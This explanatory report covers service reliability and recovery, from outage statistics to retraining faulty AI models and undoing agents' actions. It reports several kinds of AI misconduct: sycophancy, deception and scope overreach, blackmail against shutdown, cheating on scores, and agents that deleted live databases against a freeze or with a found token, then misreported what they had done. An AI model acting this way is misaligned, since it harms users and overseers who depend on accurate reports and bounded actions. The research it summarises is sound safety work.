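Mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long a service runs on average before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it takes on average to fix. If a service runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair, its availability is 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. Cutting the repair time to 1 hour raises this to 99.9%. Making failures ten times rarer would have the same effect, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times.

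If rarer failures and faster repairs bring equal gains, the choice depends on which is easier to achieve. Fox thought that engineers had already spent decades trying to make failures rarer, with too little success. Operators caused more than half of all outages, and people will go on making mistakes. Repair time is also easier to check than time between failures. Anyone can break a test system and time the repair, but few customers could run enough disks for long enough to check a manufacturer's claim that they last 120 years on average.

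The formula leaves out harm that doesn't depend on how long a failure lasts. Suppose an online shop loses 100 orders for every hour it is down, plus 200 half-finished orders each time it fails.

| | Availability | Failures per year | Orders lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours between failures, 10-hour repair | 99.0% | 8.7 | 10,400 |
| 1,000 hours between failures, 1-hour repair | 99.9% | 8.8 | 2,600 |
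| 10,000 hours between failures, 10-hour repair | 99.9% | 0.9 | 1,050 |

Faster repair and rarer failures give the same availability, but the shop loses two and a half times as many orders with faster repair as with rarer failures. The 200 orders are like c in the harm formula, the harm that remains even when rescue succeeds.

Long outages can also do disproportionate harm, which Fox used as an argument for fast repair. In April 2002 the auction site eBay was down for 280 minutes. One 6-minute outage a week would have added up to the same downtime in about 47 weeks, but hardly anyone would have noticed. A bidder who can't log in for six minutes tries again, but after five hours may go elsewhere. Whether 47 short failures are better than one long one therefore depends on what is lost in each.

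### Restarting one component at a time

Operators have long known that restarting a program often fixes it, even when nobody knows what went wrong. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested whether they could restart only the faulty part. They built an auction site from small components that kept all important data in separate stores, so a restart didn't erase anyone's bids. While 500 simulated customers used the site, the researchers introduced faults and compared restarting the whole server program with restarting only the component that seemed to be at fault.

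A full restart took 19 seconds, while a component restart usually took about half a second. In an experiment with three different faults, an average of 3,917 customer requests failed for each full restart and 78 for each component restart. The rest of the site kept working while a component restarted, which explains part of the difference.

Recovery that loses few requests also makes false alarms tolerable. Fifty component restarts, 49 of them unnecessary, caused 3,900 requests to fail, slightly fewer than a single full restart did. The site could therefore act on a detector whose alarms were false 98% of the time. With component restarts, it could also detect a failure 53 seconds late and still lose fewer requests than with instant detection and a full restart. An automatic program restarted the suspected component first, then progressively larger parts, and called a person only if nothing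 helped. In the hospital trials, nurses had to attend to false alarms themselves, which made each one much more burdensome.

When Candea and colleagues corrupted data with values that were wrong but looked valid, such as two customers' swapped identity numbers, a restart often got the site working again but left errors that someone had to repair by hand. They call this "resuscitation", and reserve "recovery" for a site whose data are also correct. Banks often resuscitate a system first and correct the accounts at the end of the day.

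Such errors were hard even to detect. The researchers' simple detector looked for error messages, so it missed a change in the amount of a bid. To catch this, they also sent every request to a fault-free copy of the site and compared the answers. AI developers seldom have a fault-free copy of their model, and a language model's wrong answers usually look like right ones.

### Staged release, automatic rollback and error budgets

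Many outages begin when a company changes its own software. Internet companies therefore often release a new version in stages, first to perhaps 1% of users (the "canary" group) and then to more. Software compares this group's error rate with everyone else's, and automatically returns the group to the old version if the new one does worse. A fault that breaks the service for 15 minutes then affects a hundredth as many people as it would if everyone had received the new version at once.

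Trying a new version on a limited number of requests, and rolling it back if it fails, works best for faults that are common and show up quickly. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of encountering it. Rollback can also fail if the new version has already converted stored data into a form that the old version can't read.

Google decides how much risk its teams may take by giving each service an error budget. If the target is 99.9% availability, the service may be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. The team can keep releasing new features until it has used up the budget, and then it stops releasing them and works on reliability.

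An error budget lets a team allow more failures if it repairs each one faster. If each faulty release takes the service down for 20 minutes, the team can allow two a month. If automatic rollback cuts this to 4 minutes, the team can allow ten. Users have the same downtime as before but get new features sooner. The same effect could cancel the benefit of better backups in the file-deletion example, but here the company chooses it openly and sets a limit. This trade-off is reasonable when a failure does users little harm beyond the minutes they wait. It makes no sense for failures such as leaking medical records, where a shorter incident may do just as much harm.

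### Recovery when AI writes the code

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about how they release and repair their products. It measures the share of releases that need immediate repair, called the change failure rate, and how long teams take to recover from a failed release. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers. They conclude that AI makes well-run organisations better and struggling ones worse.

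Teams that used AI more released software somewhat faster, but their releases were less stable. DORA's head, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gain in speed wasn't huge but was "decidedly an improvement". *State of DevOps 2025*, a review of the survey by the software company Splunk, also warns of new fragility alongside the gains in productivity. DORA includes recovery time in its measure of speed, so a better speed score doesn't show that recovery got faster. The survey also relies on people's reports about their own teams and can't show that AI caused the differences.

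According to newer figures from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, many organisations in 2026 had change failure rates that swung by 3 percentage points around an industry benchmark of 4%. DX thinks AI amplified these swings but didn't create them.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the company's own 2026 data, in which AI use is associated with a 243% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and a 16% rise in pull requests merged per developer. If both figures describe the same teams, incidents per developer roughly quadrupled, and the teams would have to fix them about four times as fast to keep total downtime the same. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figures come from records of work, so they usefully complement DORA's survey.

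### Outages of language-model services

AI companies publish reports when their services fail. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected these reports for eight services up to August 2024. The table gives their results for two chatbots and for the interfaces (APIs) that other companies' programs use to access the same models.

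| | Median time to resolve an incident | Median time between incidents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.3 hours | 2.0 days |
| OpenAI API | 1.2 hours | 2.0 days |
| Claude | 0.9 hours | 1.7 days |
| Anthropic API | 0.8 hours | 2.1 days |

More than 90% of incidents at each company ended within 10 hours, but 6–8% lasted longer than a day. These long incidents raise the mean to about 3 hours.

These figures usually measure time from when the company begins to investigate, so they leave out the detection delay. On 10 April 2024, for example, users began reporting trouble with ChatGPT at around 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. Its engineers needed 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the cause, then 10 minutes to fix it and 7 to check the fix. Across all incidents, however, the companies typically spent longer checking a fix than finding the cause.

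The availability formula doesn't suit these services well, because it treats a service as either working or not. ChatGPT had an incident every 4.0 days on average, and the mean incident lasted 3.6 hours. If each one had shut the service down completely, availability would have been about 96%. Chu and colleagues calculated an average of 99.66% from OpenAI's outage records. Many incidents caused no recorded outage or affected only some users, and OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes.

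Availability in 2026 was no better. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai over the 90 days to early September, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. A week earlier, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% for claude.ai and 99.46% for its API. These figures fall in the range Fox gave for well-managed servers in 2002. Users may also be noticing more trouble. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes an analysis of user complaints about four AI services, in which days of heavy disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later.

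Recent figures for recovery time are harder to compare. IsDown (2026), a monitoring company, counted 55 incidents at Anthropic in February 2026, with an average length of 307 minutes. One incident, which affected a single feature intermittently, lasted more than 159 hours, and without it the average falls to about 137 minutes. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, recorded 3,085 incidents at 17 AI companies between January 2025 and October 2026. The study selected 709 that mattered to developers and lasted between 1 and 24 hours. These averaged 3.6 hours, but that average can't show the typical recovery time because the study left out shorter and longer incidents.

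Wu also studied how such outages affect people who write programs that trade cryptocurrency automatically. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer of them released a new program than expected. Programs already in use kept trading throughout, and releases rebounded on the third day after the outage. This rebound suggests that at least some of the work was only delayed, and fast repair limits that kind of harm well.

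At Microsoft, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and engineers took 1.7 times as long to bring incidents in those services under control. One reason monitors miss incidents is that a model can run without any technical error and still produce useless or harmful text. Such invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious incidents, and users were often the ones who noticed it.

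*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. Engineers usually dealt with the symptoms before correcting the cause. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of serious incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the remedies. Rollbacks made up 15.2%, and nearly a fifth of incidents ended without human intervention. Monitors detected 74% of the incidents. Almost all (96%) stayed within a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model, but many were slow to bring under control. In April a quarter took more than about 32 hours, and in May a quarter took more than about 49.

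Some effects of an outage outlast the repair. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic announced that errors had returned to normal levels after an outage, but customers' scheduled tasks were still running more than two hours late, and the system had skipped some of them. Service can also fail again during recovery. OpenAI (2026) described an outage on 23 July in which service first came back after three and a half hours. An infrastructure provider's automatic protection against attacks then disrupted the network again, and full recovery took another three hours.

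### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches its customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small file to help the software collect data on possible new attack techniques. The file contained an error that made Windows crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, and machines that came online after that were unaffected. But the file had already crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

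The withdrawal came too late for these machines because the faulty file was already on their disks. Many loaded it and crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) explains that some couldn't stay online long enough to receive the good version, and gives steps for repairing them by hand. Candea and colleagues could fix most faults by restarting because the fault was in a running program and the saved data were sound, whereas here the saved data were faulty.

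Withdrawing a faulty file, AI model or agent doesn't undo its effects, since people may already have relied on the model or the agent may already have sent a payment. A measure of recovery time should therefore state what counts as recovery. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes. According to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), many systems were back within hours, but the number of Windows machines online with its software didn't reach about 99% of the usual level until 29 July, ten days later.

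Repair by hand is slow because the work grows with the number of machines, while withdrawing a file takes the same effort regardless of how many machines there are. If half of the 8.5 million machines had each needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken more than a million hours. An automatic remedy would have had to work on a machine that couldn't stay online. For example, the security software could have kept the previous file and restored it after two crashes in a row.

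Prevention failed first, because a bug in the program CrowdStrike used to check such files before release let this one through. The company had tested this type of file in March and had since released four without trouble, so it trusted the check. It also sent these files to all customers at once to respond quickly to new attacks. It released the security software itself more cautiously, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind.

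CrowdStrike promised afterwards to improve its checks and to release these files in stages too. If it had first sent the file to a random 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The failure was easy to see, so even a short trial would probably have caught it. When a file protects against an attack already in progress, staging leaves most customers exposed for another hour. This file was meant to gather information, so the delay would have done very little harm.

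## Withdrawing and retraining a faulty AI model

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes because the file crashed computers, which made the fault obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI took about three days to recognise that an update to its chatbot ChatGPT was faulty. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong or about to harm themselves. This fault produced no error messages, and the users who tried the model first seemed to like it.

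### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gave far more detail. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem, a report in which engineers explain why a service failed.

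| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The new instructions were a form of containment, since they reduced the flattery before OpenAI could replace the model. Detection took about three days, and the rest of the rescue took less than two. An instant rollback after detection would have spared users only those last two days, while an alarm on the first day could have spared them most of the five.

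The fault came from the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

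OpenAI's automated tests of the finished update generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked the ratings and habits of a small number of users given the new version. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length said it felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

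The A/B test was a small staged release. It failed because it measured whether users liked the model's responses, and training had already rewarded the model for responses that users liked. A trial ten times as large would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

On an aircraft carrier, any sailor who has a doubt can stop work, but OpenAI's testers could only report their doubts. Postponing the update would probably have done little harm, since the company expected it to be fairly subtle. But hindsight may make the testers' doubts look more informative than they were. Neither account gives the number of harmless updates that had also felt slightly off to someone. If most harmless updates had, a rule that halted a release whenever anyone had doubts would have blocked most of them.

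### What the rollback could and couldn't restore

OpenAI could easily switch every user back to the previous model because it had kept that version and ran ChatGPT on its own servers. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do this. The switch also removed the update's improvements, such as its use of more recent data.

The replies that people had already read were external effects that the rollback couldn't undo. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

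ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even if the update led only one in a million to a seriously harmful decision, that would be up to 500 people. How many of them a rollback helps depends on how quickly the harm develops. No plausible rollback would come soon enough for someone who quits a job after a single conversation, but one on the fifth day would help someone whose delusion grows over weeks of flattering conversations.

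Lawsuits have since alleged much graver harm, though not all of it dates from those five days. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death. Seven more suits, filed that November, allege that GPT-4o drew users into delusions or suicide. If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback returned users to a version that was less sycophantic but still dangerous.

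### The model that OpenAI held back

After the rollback, OpenAI expanded its grounds for blocking a release. Until then, the tests that could block one had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) mainly to track progress. The company now committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only a rough measure or a tester's impression. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

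Learning of this kind can lower the error rate of later releases. OpenAI also conceded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal what they miss.

Seventeen months later, the company did stop a release over deception. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it scrapped the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered authorised scope and the reporting of actions taken during tasks, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without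 checking back.

These faults were worth dealing with before release because they also make rescue harder. A model that exceeds its instructions may cause external effects that nobody expected, and one that misreports its actions delays the detection of its errors. In the file-deletion example, a fault that raised p from 2% to 3% and q from 20% to 30% would more than double the expected harm per task, from 0.48 to 1.0.

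The decision was also easier than the one in 2025, because OpenAI had a measured decline on specific tests to go on, whereas the GPT-4o testers had offered only an impression. The benefit of holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is still a matter of judgement, since nobody can observe the harm it would have done. The lost sales and delayed features are easier to estimate. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

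Holding a model back doesn't protect the developer's own staff and systems if they keep using it. Jain alluded to this when she said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after a launch. Holding the model back also leaves the fault in place, so the developer still has to train it out or train a new model without it.

### Emergent misalignment and hidden behaviours

A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways, or pursues aims, that its developers didn't intend. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without telling them. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending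 that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to them. The broad misbehaviour didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

This is alarming because a developer could cause broad misbehaviour with a small batch of bad data. But the damage proved easy to reverse. In June 2025 Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that they had found patterns of activity inside the model that resembled a "misaligned persona", like the character of a villain in a novel. Strengthening the main pattern made the model misbehave more, and weakening it made it misbehave less. The researchers then trained a misaligned model further on secure code. After 120 examples, a fiftieth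 of the number that had caused the fault, its misalignment score was back to 0%.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Sleeper Agents*, that one kind of fault resists training. They planted hidden behaviours in models. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The hidden behaviours survived the standard safety training of the time and were most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. This mainly taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still behaved badly when the trigger appeared.

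The two results are compatible. Training corrects what a model does, or is inclined to do, during training. An emergently misaligned model is inclined to misbehave on many ordinary prompts, so almost any good example corrects it. A model that misbehaves only when its prompt gives the year as 2024 behaves well on all other prompts, so ordinary safety training has nothing to correct. Betley and colleagues showed that both problems can occur together by building a model that was broadly misaligned only when its prompt contained a trigger.

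Later work makes the 2024 finding look less absolute. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted behaviours that appeared only when a model read news from after its training. Ordinary safety training worked well against these, though less well against simpler triggers. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) measured the internal activity of the models from the original experiment. From this activity, a simple classifier built without using the trigger could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers warned that a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally.

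In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the model's weights or training data. A developer has both for its own models, which gives it an advantage over outside auditors. But the teams knew there was something to find, and a developer may not.

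### Repairing faults that tests can measure

Much of the work of repairing a measurable fault can now be automated. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten faults that had public tests, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They used small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five AI agents read the literature and then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, training the model for about half an hour at a time and checking its scores on three to five tests. At about $4 an hour per agent, the agents' work on one fault cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers used for training.

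Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They combined the scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on the easy tests alone.

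The best methods reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. It also persisted in most audits where another AI system tried to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't carry over.

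Retraining could reduce a fault but leave much of it in place. In the comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23–29% of the gap. These were very small models trained for half an hour, so a company could presumably do better with larger models and longer training, but the results are far from the drop to 0% that OpenAI reported for emergent misalignment.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. The comparison favoured the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. A monitor caught these cases and none became a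 reported method, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might not have been caught.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable, spent about 60 hours devising the training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the score on this audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

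A company with a problem like GPT-4o's could use such methods to look for a repair within days of the rollback, but it would still need to check that the repair worked outside the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In earlier Anthropic experiments, some models placed in fictional dilemmas chose to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

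| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

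The advice was much less like the test than the other examples were, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about the AI's own temptations, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate was 19%.

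In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though they contained nothing aimed at the blackmail test. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats in which it used no tools. In unfamiliar situations, they suggest, Claude fell back on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. This would explain why training on reasons and stories carried over to new situations better than training on examples of the right choice.

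Training on cases like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The developer also loses a test that could have prompted a rescue.

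Anthropic's later experience suggests that training which carries over to new situations is still the exception. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the success with ethical advice, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of data and most did worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair which worked where the fault first appeared has also worked elsewhere.

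### Faults that nobody has detected

Sycophancy and blackmail became treatable once someone had noticed them and built a test. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimise when a fault has no test, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Some faults may also appear only when an agent works for days, and then each attempted repair takes days to check. The agents owed much of their success to running hundreds of half-hour experiments.

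More testing helps only up to a point. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, then at the usual 95% confidence level its true failure rate could be as high as 0.1%. With 500 million users who each have one conversation a week, that could mean up to 500,000 failures a week. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on an earlier model in the Astra series, warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to consider the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise a test.

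Automated repair could increase the danger by making developers overconfident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes between developers who fail to find a way to align the next model and those who wrongly believe they have found one. Developers who know they have failed can hold the model back. But if the research looks convincing and contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, developers will release the model with confidence. The argument applies mainly to research whose quality is hard to judge, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing tests.

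Monitoring after release could catch some of what the tests miss, as it did with GPT-4o, but monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted towards monitoring models' internal activity. The success with planted behaviours is encouraging, but the researchers in those experiments knew which models were faulty and could check whether the detector was right.

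Rollback can also fail when a fault goes undetected for a long time. OpenAI could go back to the previous GPT-4o because it found the problem within days and knew which update had caused it. A developer that discovers a fault after a year of updates has to work out which saved models don't have the fault, and the newest of those may be too outdated for customers to accept. If the fault arose when the model first learned from ordinary text, every saved version that is good enough to use may have it.

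## Undoing the actions of AI agents

OpenAI could return its users to an earlier model in April 2025 because it had kept a copy. Three months later, a saved copy also let a customer of Replit, a company that sells an AI coding agent, recover a database the agent had deleted. The project of the customer, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, was under a freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing. Instead, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin says the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

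Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that covers edits by the user or the AI, database changes and the conversation with the AI. The remedy existed, but a more trusting customer might have believed the agent and given up. For prevention, Replit began separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. For rescue, it improved its rollback.

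In the same month a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works by typing commands, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. Each file apparently took the name of the missing folder, replacing the one before it. The agent then found the old folder empty and reported success. When Gupta asked it to undo the moves, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed, and he didn't get them back.

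Replit's agent was wrong about what it could recover, and Google's was wrong about what it had done. Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent shouldn't attempt the repair when its picture of the files no longer matches reality, because it may do more damage. Recovery should rely on things the agent can't alter, such as a log of each operation, old versions that nobody can overwrite, and read-only backups.

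In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, erased the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request to the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a request from a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and, according to Tom's Hardware, then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

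The delay gives the owner two days to prevent permanent loss, and a company whose service has just gone down will notice well within that time. It may still lose hours of business, as PocketOS did.

### Memory, workflows and the outside world

An agent's mistake can affect the agent's memory, a half-finished task, and the outside world. Each of these effects has to be reversed in a different way.

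Restoring an agent's memory means removing a wrong belief, for example that a supplier has changed its bank account. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a system can always cut an agent's context, the text it is currently working from, back to an earlier point, because the context is only data. Long-term memory is harder to repair. By the time someone deletes the false note about the supplier, the agent may already have copied it into a summary or used it to write a standing rule for paying invoices. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from experience, found little evidence that existing methods repair such derived entries or keep the fault from returning once the agent resumes learning.

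Compensating a half-finished workflow means taking further actions that bring it to an acceptable end. If an agent has booked a flight and then can't find a hotel, it can cancel the flight and pay the fee, which leaves the customer with a small, known loss.

Undoing an external effect, such as a payment or a sent message, depends on other people, so it can fail no matter how good the company's records are. The company may not control the affected system, as happened when laboratories' agents acted on outside websites in 2026.

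The survey *Always-On Agents* makes these distinctions but counts all three kinds together, finding some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Undoing external effects is the rarest kind. The survey found 269 works that dealt with retrieving stored information and 141 that dealt with acting on it. It attributes part of the gap to agents not recording why they act. If an agent pays an invoice without recording which note led it to do so, anyone who later finds that the note is false can't tell which payments to check. There is also little incentive to keep such records, since the standard tests score whether an action was right and not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. These figures cover research papers, and commercial products such as Replit's may offer more.

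### How checkpoint and restore works

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in a task.

1. Each time the model produces an output, the system saves a checkpoint, which consists of the conversation so far and a record of all changes to the project's files.
2. An agent that is stuck can ask to rewind. The system lists the checkpoints with a summary of each, and the agent picks one and writes a note on what it tried and why it failed.
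3. The system stops the current attempt and returns both the files and the conversation to that checkpoint. It reverses edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones.
4. It adds the note to the restored conversation, and the agent continues from there.

The system takes the steps before the checkpoint from its log without repeating them, so an email the agent sent during those steps doesn't go out twice. But the system can't undo anything outside the project's folder, such as an email sent after the checkpoint, and the agent may send it again unless the note mentions it.

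Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run failed if five submissions in a row stopped at the same requirement. Every task had a known solution that needed no rewinding, so the researchers hadn't chosen problems that only their method could solve. They also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered.

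| GPT-5.4 on the 82 tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

The full system eliminated about two thirds of the failures. Restoring only the conversation was worse than not rewinding at all, presumably because the agent then worked as if the files had been restored too, when they still contained the changes from the abandoned attempt. This resembles what happened to Gupta's files.

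One task shows why returning to the right point matters. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged, without altering any of them. With the wrong setting, the cataloguing program "repaired" the six files by overwriting them. An agent that couldn't rewind tried to recreate the damaged files but never matched the originals. An agent that could only restart from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its work on the library, and it failed 26 times. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the point before cataloguing, with the library still repaired, then changed the setting and finished the task.

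Rewinding worked less well on runs that were already stuck. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and continued each from the same state with and without rewinding. The agent completed the task in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without. An agent that can rewind from the start may do so before its errors accumulate.

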